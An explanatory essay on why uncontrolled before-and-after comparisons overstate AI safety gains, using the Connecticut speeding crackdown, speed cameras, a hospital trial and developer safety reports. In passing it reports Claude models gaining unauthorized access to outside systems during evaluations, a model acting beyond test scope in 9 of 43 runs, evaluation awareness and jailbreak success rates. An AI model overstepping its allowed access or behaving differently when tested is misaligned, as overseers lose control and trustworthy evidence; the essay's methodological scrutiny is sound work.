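# Before-and-after comparisons without controls in claims that AI safety interventions worked

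## What a before-and-after comparison can and cannot show

In a before-and-after comparison, someone measures a problem, changes something, measures the problem again and treats the difference as the effect of the change. The method is old and common in road safety, medicine and public policy, and AI developers now use it to report that their safety work succeeded. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut responses that fell short of its desired behavior by 65–80%. Whether such a figure measures the effect of the work depends on what would have happened without it.

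The *intervention* is the change whose effect someone claims, such as new safety training, a filter, a product feature or a rule. The *outcome* is the quantity it should improve, such as the share of responses judged unsafe. The *counterfactual* is the value the outcome would have had over the same period without the intervention. Researchers can't observe it, because the intervention took place, so they have to estimate it. The best estimate usually comes from a *comparison group* of users, models, regions or products that went through the same period without the intervention. An *uncontrolled before-and-after comparison* has no such group. It measures one group or system before and after the intervention, and uses the earlier measurement as the estimate of the counterfactual.

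For model training there is an exact version of this. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a modification *a* as

E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ψ is the training recipe (architecture, data, random seeds and every other controllable part of training), y(a) is the outcome with the modification and y(∅) is the outcome with the recipe left alone. Both averages refer to the same recipe. Last year's score for last year's model equals y(∅) only if the intervention is the sole difference between the two models and the measurement has stayed the same.

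### The observed change as a sum

An observed change has several possible ingredients:

observed change = true effect + trend + other events + regression to the mean + instrument change + chance

Trend is movement already under way before the intervention. Other events are whatever else happened between the two measurements. Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases chosen for extreme results to give less extreme results when measured again. Instrument change is a shift in how the outcome is measured, such as a new grader (the person or model that decides whether a response is safe). Any of the six terms can be positive or negative. The comparison gives only the total on the left, so reading that total as the true effect assumes that the other five terms add up to zero.

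Sometimes researchers can estimate the terms separately. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, did so for 62 fixed speed cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. Within 500 metres of the cameras, fatal and serious accidents fell by 34%. They divided this fall into steps between the observed accident rates before and after the cameras. First they replaced the observed "before" rate with the rate they would expect given the type of road, its traffic and its record; the difference between the two measures regression to the mean. Next they adjusted for the change in national accident totals, which gives the trend. Then they adjusted for traffic that had left the road beyond any national change in traffic. They attributed the remaining difference from the observed "after" rate to slower driving. Each step starts where the previous one ends, so the four parts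 add up to the total fall.

Of the 34-percentage-point fall, regression to the mean accounted for 18 points, trend for 5, diverted traffic for 5 and slower driving for 6. The cameras caused the diverted traffic and the slower driving, so their estimated effect was a fall of 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 26% fall to a 9% rise. The 6 points for slower driving are what was left after subtracting the other three, so they also include any chance variation and the effects of any unmeasured events.

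For all injury accidents at the same cameras, the observed fall of 26% was close to the cameras' estimated effect of 25%, because an upward national trend (4 points) roughly offset regression to the mean (5 points). The uncorrected figure was therefore about right for this outcome but three times too large for the other, and a reader could not have told which was which from the uncorrected figures alone.

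### The Connecticut crackdown

The classic worked example is Connecticut's 1955 crackdown on speeding. That year, 324 people died in traffic accidents in the state, the highest number of the decade. On December 23, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their license for thirty days for a first offense, sixty days for a second, and indefinitely for a third. He appointed the local judges and threatened not to reappoint those who seemed lax. Suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956.

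By the end of June there had been 22 fewer deaths than a year earlier, a 15% reduction, and Ribicoff announced that "we have saved lives". After a bad late summer, there had been 194 deaths by the beginning of September, against 195 at the same point in 1955. Officials instead argued that deaths were rising nationally and that Connecticut's traffic had grown. The autumn was better, and the year ended with 284 deaths. Ribicoff claimed a 12.3% reduction and called the program "definitely worthwhile".

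In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), the psychologist Donald Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross examined this claim. They named six rival explanations that a comparison of two years cannot exclude, then looked for data that could exclude them. They relied mainly on annual deaths from 1951 to 1959, which let them replace the two-year comparison with an interrupted time series (many measurements before an intervention and many after).

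*History* means specific events between the two measurements. For example, 1956 might have been unusually dry, or the new car models much safer, but Campbell and Ross thought neither likely and found no more plausible event. More recently, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, announced in late September 2025 that OpenAI had begun testing a system that moves sensitive conversations to a different model mid-chat (quoted in Willison, 2025). Any fall in bad responses among users that autumn could reflect this routing as well as the updated default model.

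Gradual changes that would have happened without the intervention are called *maturation*, a term from studies of growing children. Maturation poorly explains the fall in Connecticut's death count, which had drifted upward until 1955 and turned down only afterward, even though deaths per mile driven had been falling for years as roads and medical care improved. In AI, if a family of models has given fewer unsafe responses with every release, the next release would probably have continued the decline whatever the developer added to it. Accounting for a trend can even reverse the conclusion. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) describes a hypothetical organization whose results were better after it deployed an AI system than before. Its results had already been improving, and the system made them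 worse than the earlier trend projected.

Another problem is *testing*, where measuring an outcome changes it. Publicity about the 1955 death toll could have made drivers more careful in 1956 even without a crackdown. König and colleagues point to evidence that developers increasingly tune training data toward benchmark tasks. If developers do the same for a published safety benchmark, later scores could improve without any improvement in behavior outside the benchmark.

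Campbell and Ross call a change in the measuring instrument *instrumentation*. Recorded suicides in Prussia jumped by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from local police. Campbell and Ross found no such change in Connecticut, but they warned that administrators who reform a policy often reform the record-keeping at the same time. Campbell's *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) gives an example from Chicago. When Orlando Wilson reorganized the police force, reported petty thefts rose sharply because the police had begun recording complaints properly, while the murder count hardly changed. An intervention can also distort the measurement directly. In Connecticut, analysts estimated miles driven from gasoline sales. Slower drivers use less fuel per mile, so a successful speeding crackdown would have made the estimated mileage too low and the death rate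 per mile too high, hiding part of the improvement. An AI developer runs the same risk when it introduces a new grader or a new definition of "unsafe" together with a new model. OpenAI warned in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that its new mental health evaluations "may evolve over time".

*Instability* is ordinary fluctuation. Campbell and Ross remarked that a 12.3% drop in a single township would impress nobody. A whole state has larger numbers, but they are still too small to settle the matter. If deaths occurred independently and at a constant rate, the difference between two annual totals of this size would have a standard deviation of about 25. A fall of 40 would then be roughly 1.6 standard deviations, before allowing for conditions that affect a whole year's deaths. The real series varied more than that. The fall of 1956 was less than half the size of the previous year's rise,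 and although it was the largest fall in the series, it only narrowly exceeded those of 1952, 1954 and 1958. A single training run poses the same problem in AI. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a small-model training study, reports that it could not separate the effects of its training changes from noise because it had no repeated runs with different random seeds.

The most damaging rival explanation in Connecticut was *regression to the mean*. Campbell illustrates it with a fluctuating series, even one of pure random error, in which the point after the highest so far will on average be lower. Connecticut's record year had very probably prompted the crackdown, so some fall in 1956 was likely with or without it. Campbell sardonically advised officials who need a favorable result, valid or not, to "pick the very worst year, and the very worst social unit." AI developers can end up doing something similar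 for a good reason, because hard test cases are more informative. OpenAI built the evaluations in its addendum around cases where its existing models were falling short. To the extent that such failures are partly bad luck, a later model will look better on those cases even if it is no safer.

### What the neighboring states added

A longer series helps rule out some of these rival explanations, but it does little to rule out history, because an outside event in early 1956 would change the trend just as a crackdown would. To check for such events, Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Deaths per 100,000 people fell in all five states in 1956. They fell more in Rhode Island, where they had also risen sharply in 1955, than in Connecticut. So Rhode Island, which had no crackdown, did better than Connecticut on the two-year comparison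 that Ribicoff relied on.

The later years look more favorable to the governor. From 1957 to 1959 the rate kept falling in Connecticut and rose steadily in Rhode Island, and the gap between Connecticut and the four states together widened every year. Regression can explain a fall after a record year, but it's hard to see how it would explain three more years of relative improvement. Campbell and Ross also noted that the comparison could understate the effect, because drivers who slowed down in Connecticut may have slowed down across the border too.

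The education researcher Gene Glass then ran a formal statistical analysis in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* (1968), using monthly deaths per 100 million miles driven for the 60 months before the crackdown and the 48 months after. He noticed that deaths peaked each winter and fell from December to January in six of the eight winters he could check. The drop two years after the crackdown began was almost as large as the one credited to the crackdown. Ribicoff had acted at a seasonal peak as well as at the end of a record year.

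With the seasonal cycle removed, Connecticut's own series was inconclusive. Relative to the average of the other four states, its rate fell by about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, and Glass put the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at 0.065. He called this statistically reliable evidence of an abrupt fall. The evidence looks weaker when the difference is broken down, because only 0.15 of the 0.41 was a fall in Connecticut and the rest was an estimated rise in the other states. At the best-fitting settings of his model, only Massachusetts had a statistically significant shift of its own, and its rate rose with no comparable change in enforcement. Glass also did not correct for regression to the mean, and said he did not know how to.

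Campbell and Ross concluded that there was a sustained downward trend "but no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had caused it. They wrote that the bad year had likely triggered the policy, which seriously complicated the inference. A year later, Campbell wrote that he and Ross were impressed by the figures for 1957 to 1959 and were now willing to say that the crackdown had some effect beyond regression to the mean. He also described Glass's test on the Connecticut series alone as statistically significant, a stronger claim than any Glass had made about it. The earlier, more cautious conclusion seems better supported. An effect is plausible, mainly because of the later years, but its size is unknown, and the analysis does not support 12.3% as an estimate.

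The same method gave a much clearer result for another outcome. Suspensions for speeding, as a share of all license suspensions, jumped well outside their earlier range in 1956, which leaves no real doubt that enforcement changed. That change was easy to see because it was abrupt and the series had been steady. A modest change in a fluctuating series is among the hardest to detect when it starts right after the series' worst value.

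Campbell and Ross thought a study without controls could still have value. Under their rule, a causal interpretation stands until someone offers a specific, plausible rival explanation. A critic has to say what else happened and in which direction it would have shifted the result, not just that something else might have happened. Whoever makes the causal claim must also look for rival explanations rather than wait for critics to raise them.

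### Laboratory evidence and field evidence

An AI developer who kept a checkpoint, or saved version of a model, from before an intervention can run it today on the same prompts as the new model and with the same grader. This comes close to rerunning 1956 in Connecticut without the crackdown, which the state could not do. Outside events such as weather, news and changes in user habits, and any trends in them, then cannot explain a difference between the two models' results.

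Rerunning the old model may not remove selection effects. If someone assembled the prompts from the old model's failures, the rerun still tests that model's weak spots and may miss the new model's. Instrument change returns if the developer copies the old model's score from an earlier report instead of rerunning the model and regrading its responses. The old model's name can also be ambiguous. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI took the values for previously launched models from the latest versions of those models, so a score listed under an older name may not describe the version users had at launch. Chance also remains, both in which responses a model produces and in how a training run turns out.

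What a comparison shows also depends on what else differs between the two checkpoints. If only the safety training differs, the comparison is close to the one in König and colleagues' definition. Two successive public releases usually differ in much more. König and colleagues treat calendar time as a prominent confounder (something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome) in research on released models, because architectures and training data have changed over the same years. Newer models with a new architecture may score better for reasons other than the architecture. A gap between two releases can therefore be real and still give little evidence of which change caused it.

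Laboratory results also do not show how much harm reaches people. OpenAI cautions in the addendum that its error rates on these deliberately difficult cases do not represent average production traffic. A large percentage fall in errors on hard cases could accompany either a small or a large fall among real users, depending on how often such conversations occur and how users write.

Field evidence, which measures what happens after deployment, addresses that question more directly but brings back all six terms. The people using the product change from month to month, attackers learn what still works, and traffic shifts between features and countries. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates during a study, spillovers between participants and unsanctioned AI use in the control group among the threats specific to this field. These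 can spoil even a randomized trial. Researchers who reach a model only through its provider's interface may not know that it has been updated. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) includes among such threats a before-and-after study that spans an unannounced model update, where the apparent treatment effect may be a difference between versions.

An intervention can cause a real drop in recorded incidents that still overstates its benefit, because some of the harm may have moved elsewhere. The speed cameras sent some drivers to other roads, which made the roads with cameras safer but may have moved some accidents to the other roads. A stricter filter could likewise push some users with harmful aims to a different product. The developer would then record a real fall in incidents on its own product, while total harm might hardly change.

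When randomization isn't possible, Wilder and Zhou ask deployment studies to report at least the trend in the outcome before launch and any change in the population from before to after. Developers often already have both in their logs. In the Connecticut case, a comparable record, a table of annual deaths going back to 1951, was enough to change the argument.

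## How often AI safety claims rest on such comparisons

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI safety claims rest on before-and-after comparisons without controls. A count would collect the claims that developers, platforms and regulators make for their safety measures, and record whether each came with a baseline, a comparison group, a margin of error and a follow-up. Researchers have counted related things, and their results suggest that missing information would hinder such a count from the start.

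*Frontier Lag* (2026), the largest audit, covers 12,668 academic papers that tested AI systems. It records how the papers describe those systems, not how well they support claims about interventions. Among papers that tested a model capable of step-by-step reasoning, only 21.2% disclosed anywhere in the full text whether they had used the reasoning mode. Readers often could not tell from the methods section which model the researchers had tested. Such gaps can undermine a before-and-after comparison. For example, if the researchers used reasoning only in the later test, readers would not know that a setting had changed along with the model.

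*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, includes an audit, but it has only ten entries and settles little. Its interval for the correlation between a model's capability and attackers' success includes both negative and positive values. The survey is more useful here for its point that attack papers and developers' safety reports may both reflect selective reporting, so neither is an unbiased census. Even a complete count of published claims would probably miss many interventions that seemed to do nothing, because developers have little reason to announce them.

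### Results from only one side of the safeguard

Some safety reports do not include the results needed for even a before-and-after comparison. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish both pre-mitigation evaluations, which test what a model can do before the developer adds safety measures, and post-mitigation evaluations, which test the model with those measures in place. They argue that most developers publish only one of the two.

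Of the seven systems examined, OpenAI's o1 had the fullest account, with results from before and after mitigation. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but published no post-mitigation results, while Google published only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, Alibaba gave basic post-mitigation results for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. All of these systems date from 2024 or early 2025, so the findings reflect practice at that time.

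A developer can run both evaluations on the same model in the same week, first with the safeguards off and then with them on. The result with safeguards off serves as the counterfactual, and no outside trend can explain the difference. With only the post-mitigation result, a reader can't tell whether a model gives few dangerous answers because the safeguards work or because it contains little dangerous knowledge.

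Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from its score on a chemistry test, with questions mild enough not to trigger safety filters. GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three with fewer than 15%. On compliance alone, o1 and Gemini look alike, although o1's higher test score suggests it could have revealed much more. The contrast between o1 and GPT-4o, which had similar test scores, is better evidence that o1's safeguards were working. But the two models differ in many ways, so the contrast can't show which safeguard was responsible.

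The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, describes a fuller approach in its report on safeguards. Developers test safeguards individually and in combination, and some have begun to estimate how much the whole system reduces risk compared with an "unmitigated baseline". The Forum presents these estimates as exploratory and cautions that findings may depend heavily on how closely the test conditions match real use.

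### Safeguards in real use

There is even less evidence from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers. Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still relatively often, and performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk afterwards. The experts want more access to data on how people use deployed models, which the companies mostly hold. They considered it too early to assess in detail any effect of legal measures such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 on actual risks.

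A review from October 2026 shows how a reassuring conclusion can be right even when the safeguards contributed little to the outcome. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) is low. Part of the argument is a projection from experience with earlier models, much like the projections in the previous section. Anthropic lists two ways this reasoning could fail: models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be more common than the company believes.

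Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also gave them a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence alone would have.

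If they are right, the absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that the safeguards would hold for a more capable model. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked it.

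### A reading sheet

Seven questions bring out most of what a reader needs to know about a claim that an intervention worked.

1. What changed? The answer should include everything that differed between the two measurements, whether or not the developer presents it as part of the intervention.
2. Which two results did the developer compare, and in what unit? A rise from 40% to 60% is 20 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms.
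3. How did the developer choose the cases?
4. Who graded the responses, and did the grader and the definitions stay the same?
5. How long was the post-intervention window?
6. What served as the comparison: an old score, a rerun of the old checkpoint, or users who went without the intervention?
7. How much uncertainty did the developer report? Sample sizes, intervals and repeated runs all belong here.

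A model's name is often not enough to answer the first and sixth questions, because the system behind it can change. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording the access date, exact version, settings and any visible safeguards around the model. It also recommends noting whether anyone reproduced the result after the provider's next update. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting checklist, asks which choices of data, prompts, scoring and access conditions make a comparison between versions fair. If a report claims a trend, the checklist also asks for the assumptions behind that claim and what would count against it.

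### OpenAI's safety summaries

On May 14, 2026, OpenAI announced two related changes to ChatGPT in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. The company had updated its policies and training so that the model would better notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. It had also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation into later ones. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others.

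OpenAI reported four gains in how often the model gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, safe responses "improved by" 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. Those tests were run on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

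The two pairs of figures reflect different changes. The first presumably reflects only the new training and policies, since the summaries carry information between conversations. The second may reflect both the summaries and the training that taught the model to use them.

The *unit* is unclear, and OpenAI gives no base rates. The natural reading is a relative increase. If the model gave a safe response in a share *p* of cases before the change, and that share rose by a proportion *r*, then the share of failures fell by

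rp / (1 − p)

The same 50% improvement could therefore describe very different results. A rise from 20% to 30% safe responses removes an eighth of the failures, while a rise from 60% to 90% removes three quarters. A smaller percentage improvement can even remove a larger share of the failures than a bigger one. If safe responses in the harm-to-others cases began at 80%, the 16% improvement raised them to about 93% and removed nearly two thirds of the failures.

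Before the update, the model failed at least a third of these suicide and self-harm tests. Safe responses can't exceed 100%, so if OpenAI meant a relative rise of 50%, they started at no more than 67%. If it meant 50 percentage points, they started at no more than 50%.

The *cases* were conversations that OpenAI designed to be challenging and to imitate high-risk situations. OpenAI does not say whether it picked them because an earlier model had failed them, as it did for the evaluations behind its October 2025 update. It does not name the *grader* either. Mental health professionals advised on when to create a summary and how long to use it, but OpenAI does not say that they graded the output. There is no *post-intervention window*, because all four figures come from tests, not from users.

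OpenAI also doesn't say what the second pair of figures compares. They might compare GPT-5.5 Instant with and without summaries, which would be a good test of the summaries. They might instead compare the updated system with an older one, in which case any other difference between the two systems could have contributed to the result.

OpenAI gives neither the number of test conversations nor an interval for any of the four gains. The uncertainty depends heavily on that number. If safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, for example, the 95% interval for that 20-point rise would run from about 1 to 39 points with 50 independent conversations in each condition, and from about 14 to 26 points with 500.

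Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI reports rating the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, with average scores of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. Those scores measure the quality of the summaries, but a good summary doesn't necessarily change the response that follows. OpenAI also compared responses with and without summaries in everyday chats and found no meaningful user preference. This is the clearest comparison in the announcement, but it tests for side effects rather than benefits.

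### More claims side by side

The table below lists these results with three others from recent industry practice. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update on technical safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) collected developers' figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum cites Anthropic's classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, as a defense against universal jailbreaks (techniques that unlock many kinds of harmful request at once). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports the last claim, which concerns safety tests of Anthropic's models by the company and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

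| Claim | Comparison | Cases and window | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe responses up 50% and 16% in long conversations | Not stated | Simulated high-risk conversations; no deployment window | Base rates, sample size, interval, grader |
| OpenAI: safe responses up 52% and 39% across conversations | Not stated | Simulated conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant; no deployment window | The same, plus the share due to the summaries |
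| OpenAI: no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats | Responses with and without summaries | Internal testing | Sample size and the smallest loss the test could detect |
| Developers, in Bengio and colleagues: prompt injections succeed less often | Successive models, each shortly after release | Up to ten attempts per attack; models from April 2024 to July 2025 | Which changes to the models caused the fall |
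| Anthropic, in the Frontier Model Forum report: classifiers held off universal jailbreaks | None in the Forum's summary | Thousands of hours of attacks by human testers | Whether the defense lasts as attackers adapt |
| Anthropic and the UK institute, in XenoSpectrum: newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 | Different models | Safety tests, not ordinary use | Whether training or evaluation awareness explains it |

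The first three rows cover every claim about effects in OpenAI's announcement. The others rely on second-hand summaries, which may leave out details given in the original publications. The selection is illustrative and far too small to show how common any weakness is. It includes no laws or other regulatory measures.

Success rates for prompt injection also depend on whether they are measured per try or over several tries. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries still succeed about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of working, that chance would be under 7%. A developer could then truthfully publish either figure, but the per-try rate would make the system sound much safer.

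In the last row, both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and they agree that newer models behaved better. They disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognizing the test. Comparing the models' results can't resolve this, because either cause would produce the same fall in scores.

### Why the designs are weak

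Bengio and colleagues attribute the gaps in evidence partly to the pace of AI development and deployment, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect data systematically. A developer may replace a model before a six-month study of its users ends.

The worst outcomes are also rare, and small counts make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during evaluations. If Anthropic introduced a safeguard and then recorded one such incident over an equally long period of similar use, the count would have fallen by 75%. But if the safeguard did nothing, each of the five incidents would be equally likely to occur in either period, and the chance of at most one occurring in the second would be 6 in 32,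 or about 19%.

Anthropic's first count was also incomplete. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. If one period were searched the first way and another the second way, a difference in their incident counts could come from the change in search method rather than a change in how often incidents occurred.

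Testers can provoke bad behavior more often than it occurs in use, but they may still have few cases to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs are treated as independent. If a later model did the same in four of 43 runs, the rate would have more than halved, but chance could easily explain the difference.

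Companies keep some of the better evidence confidential. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That assessment concerned the pace of AI research, but safety results can raise the same concern when they reveal how a company trains its models. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that readers can judge it.

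A company with a large improvement to announce also has little to gain from a controlled study that might show a smaller one. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left the team in August 2026 and was about to join METR, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would do them too much harm. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the industry, acknowledges that internal testing teams may have blind spots caused by organizational biases.

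Speed and rarity largely explain why developers publish so few comparison groups and long follow-ups, but not why they leave out base rates and sample sizes. OpenAI needed the base rates to calculate its four percentages, and a competitor could probably learn little from them.

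## Checking whether the test cases were chosen because the old model failed

Developers often build safety tests from conversations that went badly. This is a sensible way to find things to fix, but it biases any later comparison between the old model and a new one in the new model's favor. The old model scores badly partly because the cases were chosen for its failures. Retesting the old model unchanged would show some improvement, and testing a different model that was no safer would show more.

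The statistical reason is regression to the mean. Suppose someone measures the same cases twice, and the two sets of scores have the same mean and the same spread. The best straight-line prediction of a case's second score is then

expected second score = mean + correlation × (first score − mean)

The correlation shows how consistent the two measurements are. At a correlation of 1, the predicted second score equals the first, and at 0 the prediction is the mean because the first score carries no information. With a mean of 50 and a correlation of 0.6, a case that first scored 90 should score about 74 the second time. The score can fall without anything pushing it down because part of the 90 came from luck or a temporary condition, and on average those don't repeat.

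When cases are picked at random, unusually high and unusually low first scores balance out, so the average stays the same on a retest. If someone keeps only the cases at one end of the range, the scores no longer balance out and the average shifts.

### The Camden hospital trial

Medicine offers an unusually clear example. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers in New Jersey ran a program for "superutilizers", patients who are hospitalized repeatedly. After discharge, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them at home, went with them to medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The program attracted national attention, and federal money helped spread versions of it to other cities. The evidence for it was thin at that stage. It consisted of a before-and-after analysis of spending on 36 patients and a study that matched 149 patients at four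 expansion sites with similar people outside the program.

Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 hospitalized patients to the program or to usual care. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the program's patients were readmitted, compared with 61.7% of those given usual care. After adjustment, the program's rate was 0.82 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −6 to 7.6). The trial would have detected a large benefit but could have missed a small one.

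In a before-and-after comparison, however, the program's own patients were 38 percentage points less likely to be admitted to a hospital in the six months after enrollment than in the six months before. The eligibility rule accounts for that drop. Patients could enroll only if they had at least one other admission in the preceding six months, so the "before" figure had to be 100%, and the "after" figure was 62%. The control patients had met the same rule, and their admissions fell by a similar amount without the program.

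Finkelstein and colleagues then tried an earlier baseline. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before enrollment, the same patients' probability of admission had risen by 29 points. So the same patients and follow-up period could make the program look very helpful or very harmful, depending on which six months served as "before". The randomized comparison put the effect near zero.

The staff's hard work probably made the 38-point fall easier to believe. The average patient received 7.6 home visits, and 95% had at least three contacts with the team. An AI safety team that has spent months on an update will probably also find an improvement in its scores easier to believe.

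### A worked example with 10,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 test prompts. Its model gives an unsafe answer 2% of the time on 9,000 of them and 30% of the time on the other 1,000, so the average failure rate is 4.8%. If the developer runs every prompt once and keeps the ones that fail, it can expect to keep 180 from the large group and 300 from the small one, or 480 in total.

The developer runs the same model on those 480 prompts again. The model fails 2% of the 180 and 30% of the 300, or about 94 prompts (19.5%). It failed all 480 on the first run because the developer had kept only prompts the model failed. Comparing the two runs would therefore show a drop in unsafe answers of about four fifths, even though the model had not changed. The formula gives the same result. If a failure counts as 1 and a safe answer as 0, the correlation between two runs on the same prompt is about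 0.154, and 0.048 + 0.154 × (1 − 0.048) = 0.195.

Next, the developer tries a different model. It also fails 4.8% of the time on average, but its weak spots are unrelated to the old model's. The 480 prompts are therefore an ordinary sample for it, and it fails on them 4.8% of the time. That looks like a 75% improvement over the old model's 19.5%, even though the two models are equally safe. The new model has its own weak prompts, but most of them are outside the 480 because nobody searched for them.

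Rerunning the old model therefore removes the error that comes from bad luck, but not the error that comes from testing on the old model's weak spots.

Unrelated weaknesses are an extreme case, since successive models from one company probably share many. Suppose the new model's failures correlate with the old model's half as strongly as the old model's repeated runs correlate with each other. An equally safe new model would then fail about 12% of the 480 prompts and look 38% safer. Selecting prompts more carefully increases the bias. If the developer keeps only prompts that the old model failed three times out of three, hardly any chance failures are left, and the old model fails about 30% of the remaining prompts on a further run. An equally safe model with unrelated weaknesses still fails 4.8%, so the apparent improvement grows to 84%.

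The 480 prompts are still useful for checking whether the new model has fixed the old model's known failures, which a developer needs to know. The 75% figure is misleading only if someone reads it as a measure of the model's safety in general.

The role of chance in a single failure depends on the model and its settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, the grader's verdict changed at least once on 18–28% of the prompts. Even at temperature zero, where the output should hardly vary, 5–12% of verdicts changed between seeds, partly because the grader was inconsistent. These percentages may not apply to the leading commercial models, which are far larger.

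Selecting on one run also misses many weak prompts. In the invented example, 700 of the 1,000 weak prompts pass their single run and never enter the test. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in real evaluations, where 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure in three tries, which is too few to distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails occasionally. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) likewise treats each response as one draw from a distribution, so seeing no failures in a few draws doesn't mean the failure rate is zero.

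### Test sets built against a particular model

The bias toward models that played no part in building the test also appears in real data. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a filtering method that makes a test harder by deleting examples that are easy for a chosen model. The method trains many simple classifiers on the chosen model's internal representation of the examples, deletes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. The researchers filtered four standard datasets using each of 18 language models in turn, then ranked all 18 on the remaining examples.

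Nearly every model ranked lower when it had served as the filter, usually by several places, and none ranked higher. Bad luck in one training run can't explain the drop, because the researchers trained the ranked copies separately from those used for filtering. This was in effect a rerun of the old model, and it didn't eliminate the drop.

The rankings also changed with the filter. On one dataset, most models had scored 80–90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, so a few examples could change the ranking. The filters also tended to keep examples on which human annotators had disagreed. A developer who collects failures may likewise end up with many cases where the grader's verdict was debatable.

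Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same penalty in two datasets that people had written to fool a particular model, though two were too few for a firm conclusion. They advised testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it. Their models are now several generations old, and the tasks were reading and reasoning exercises, not safety tests, so the size of the penalty today is uncertain. The mechanism, however, doesn't depend on the kind of model.

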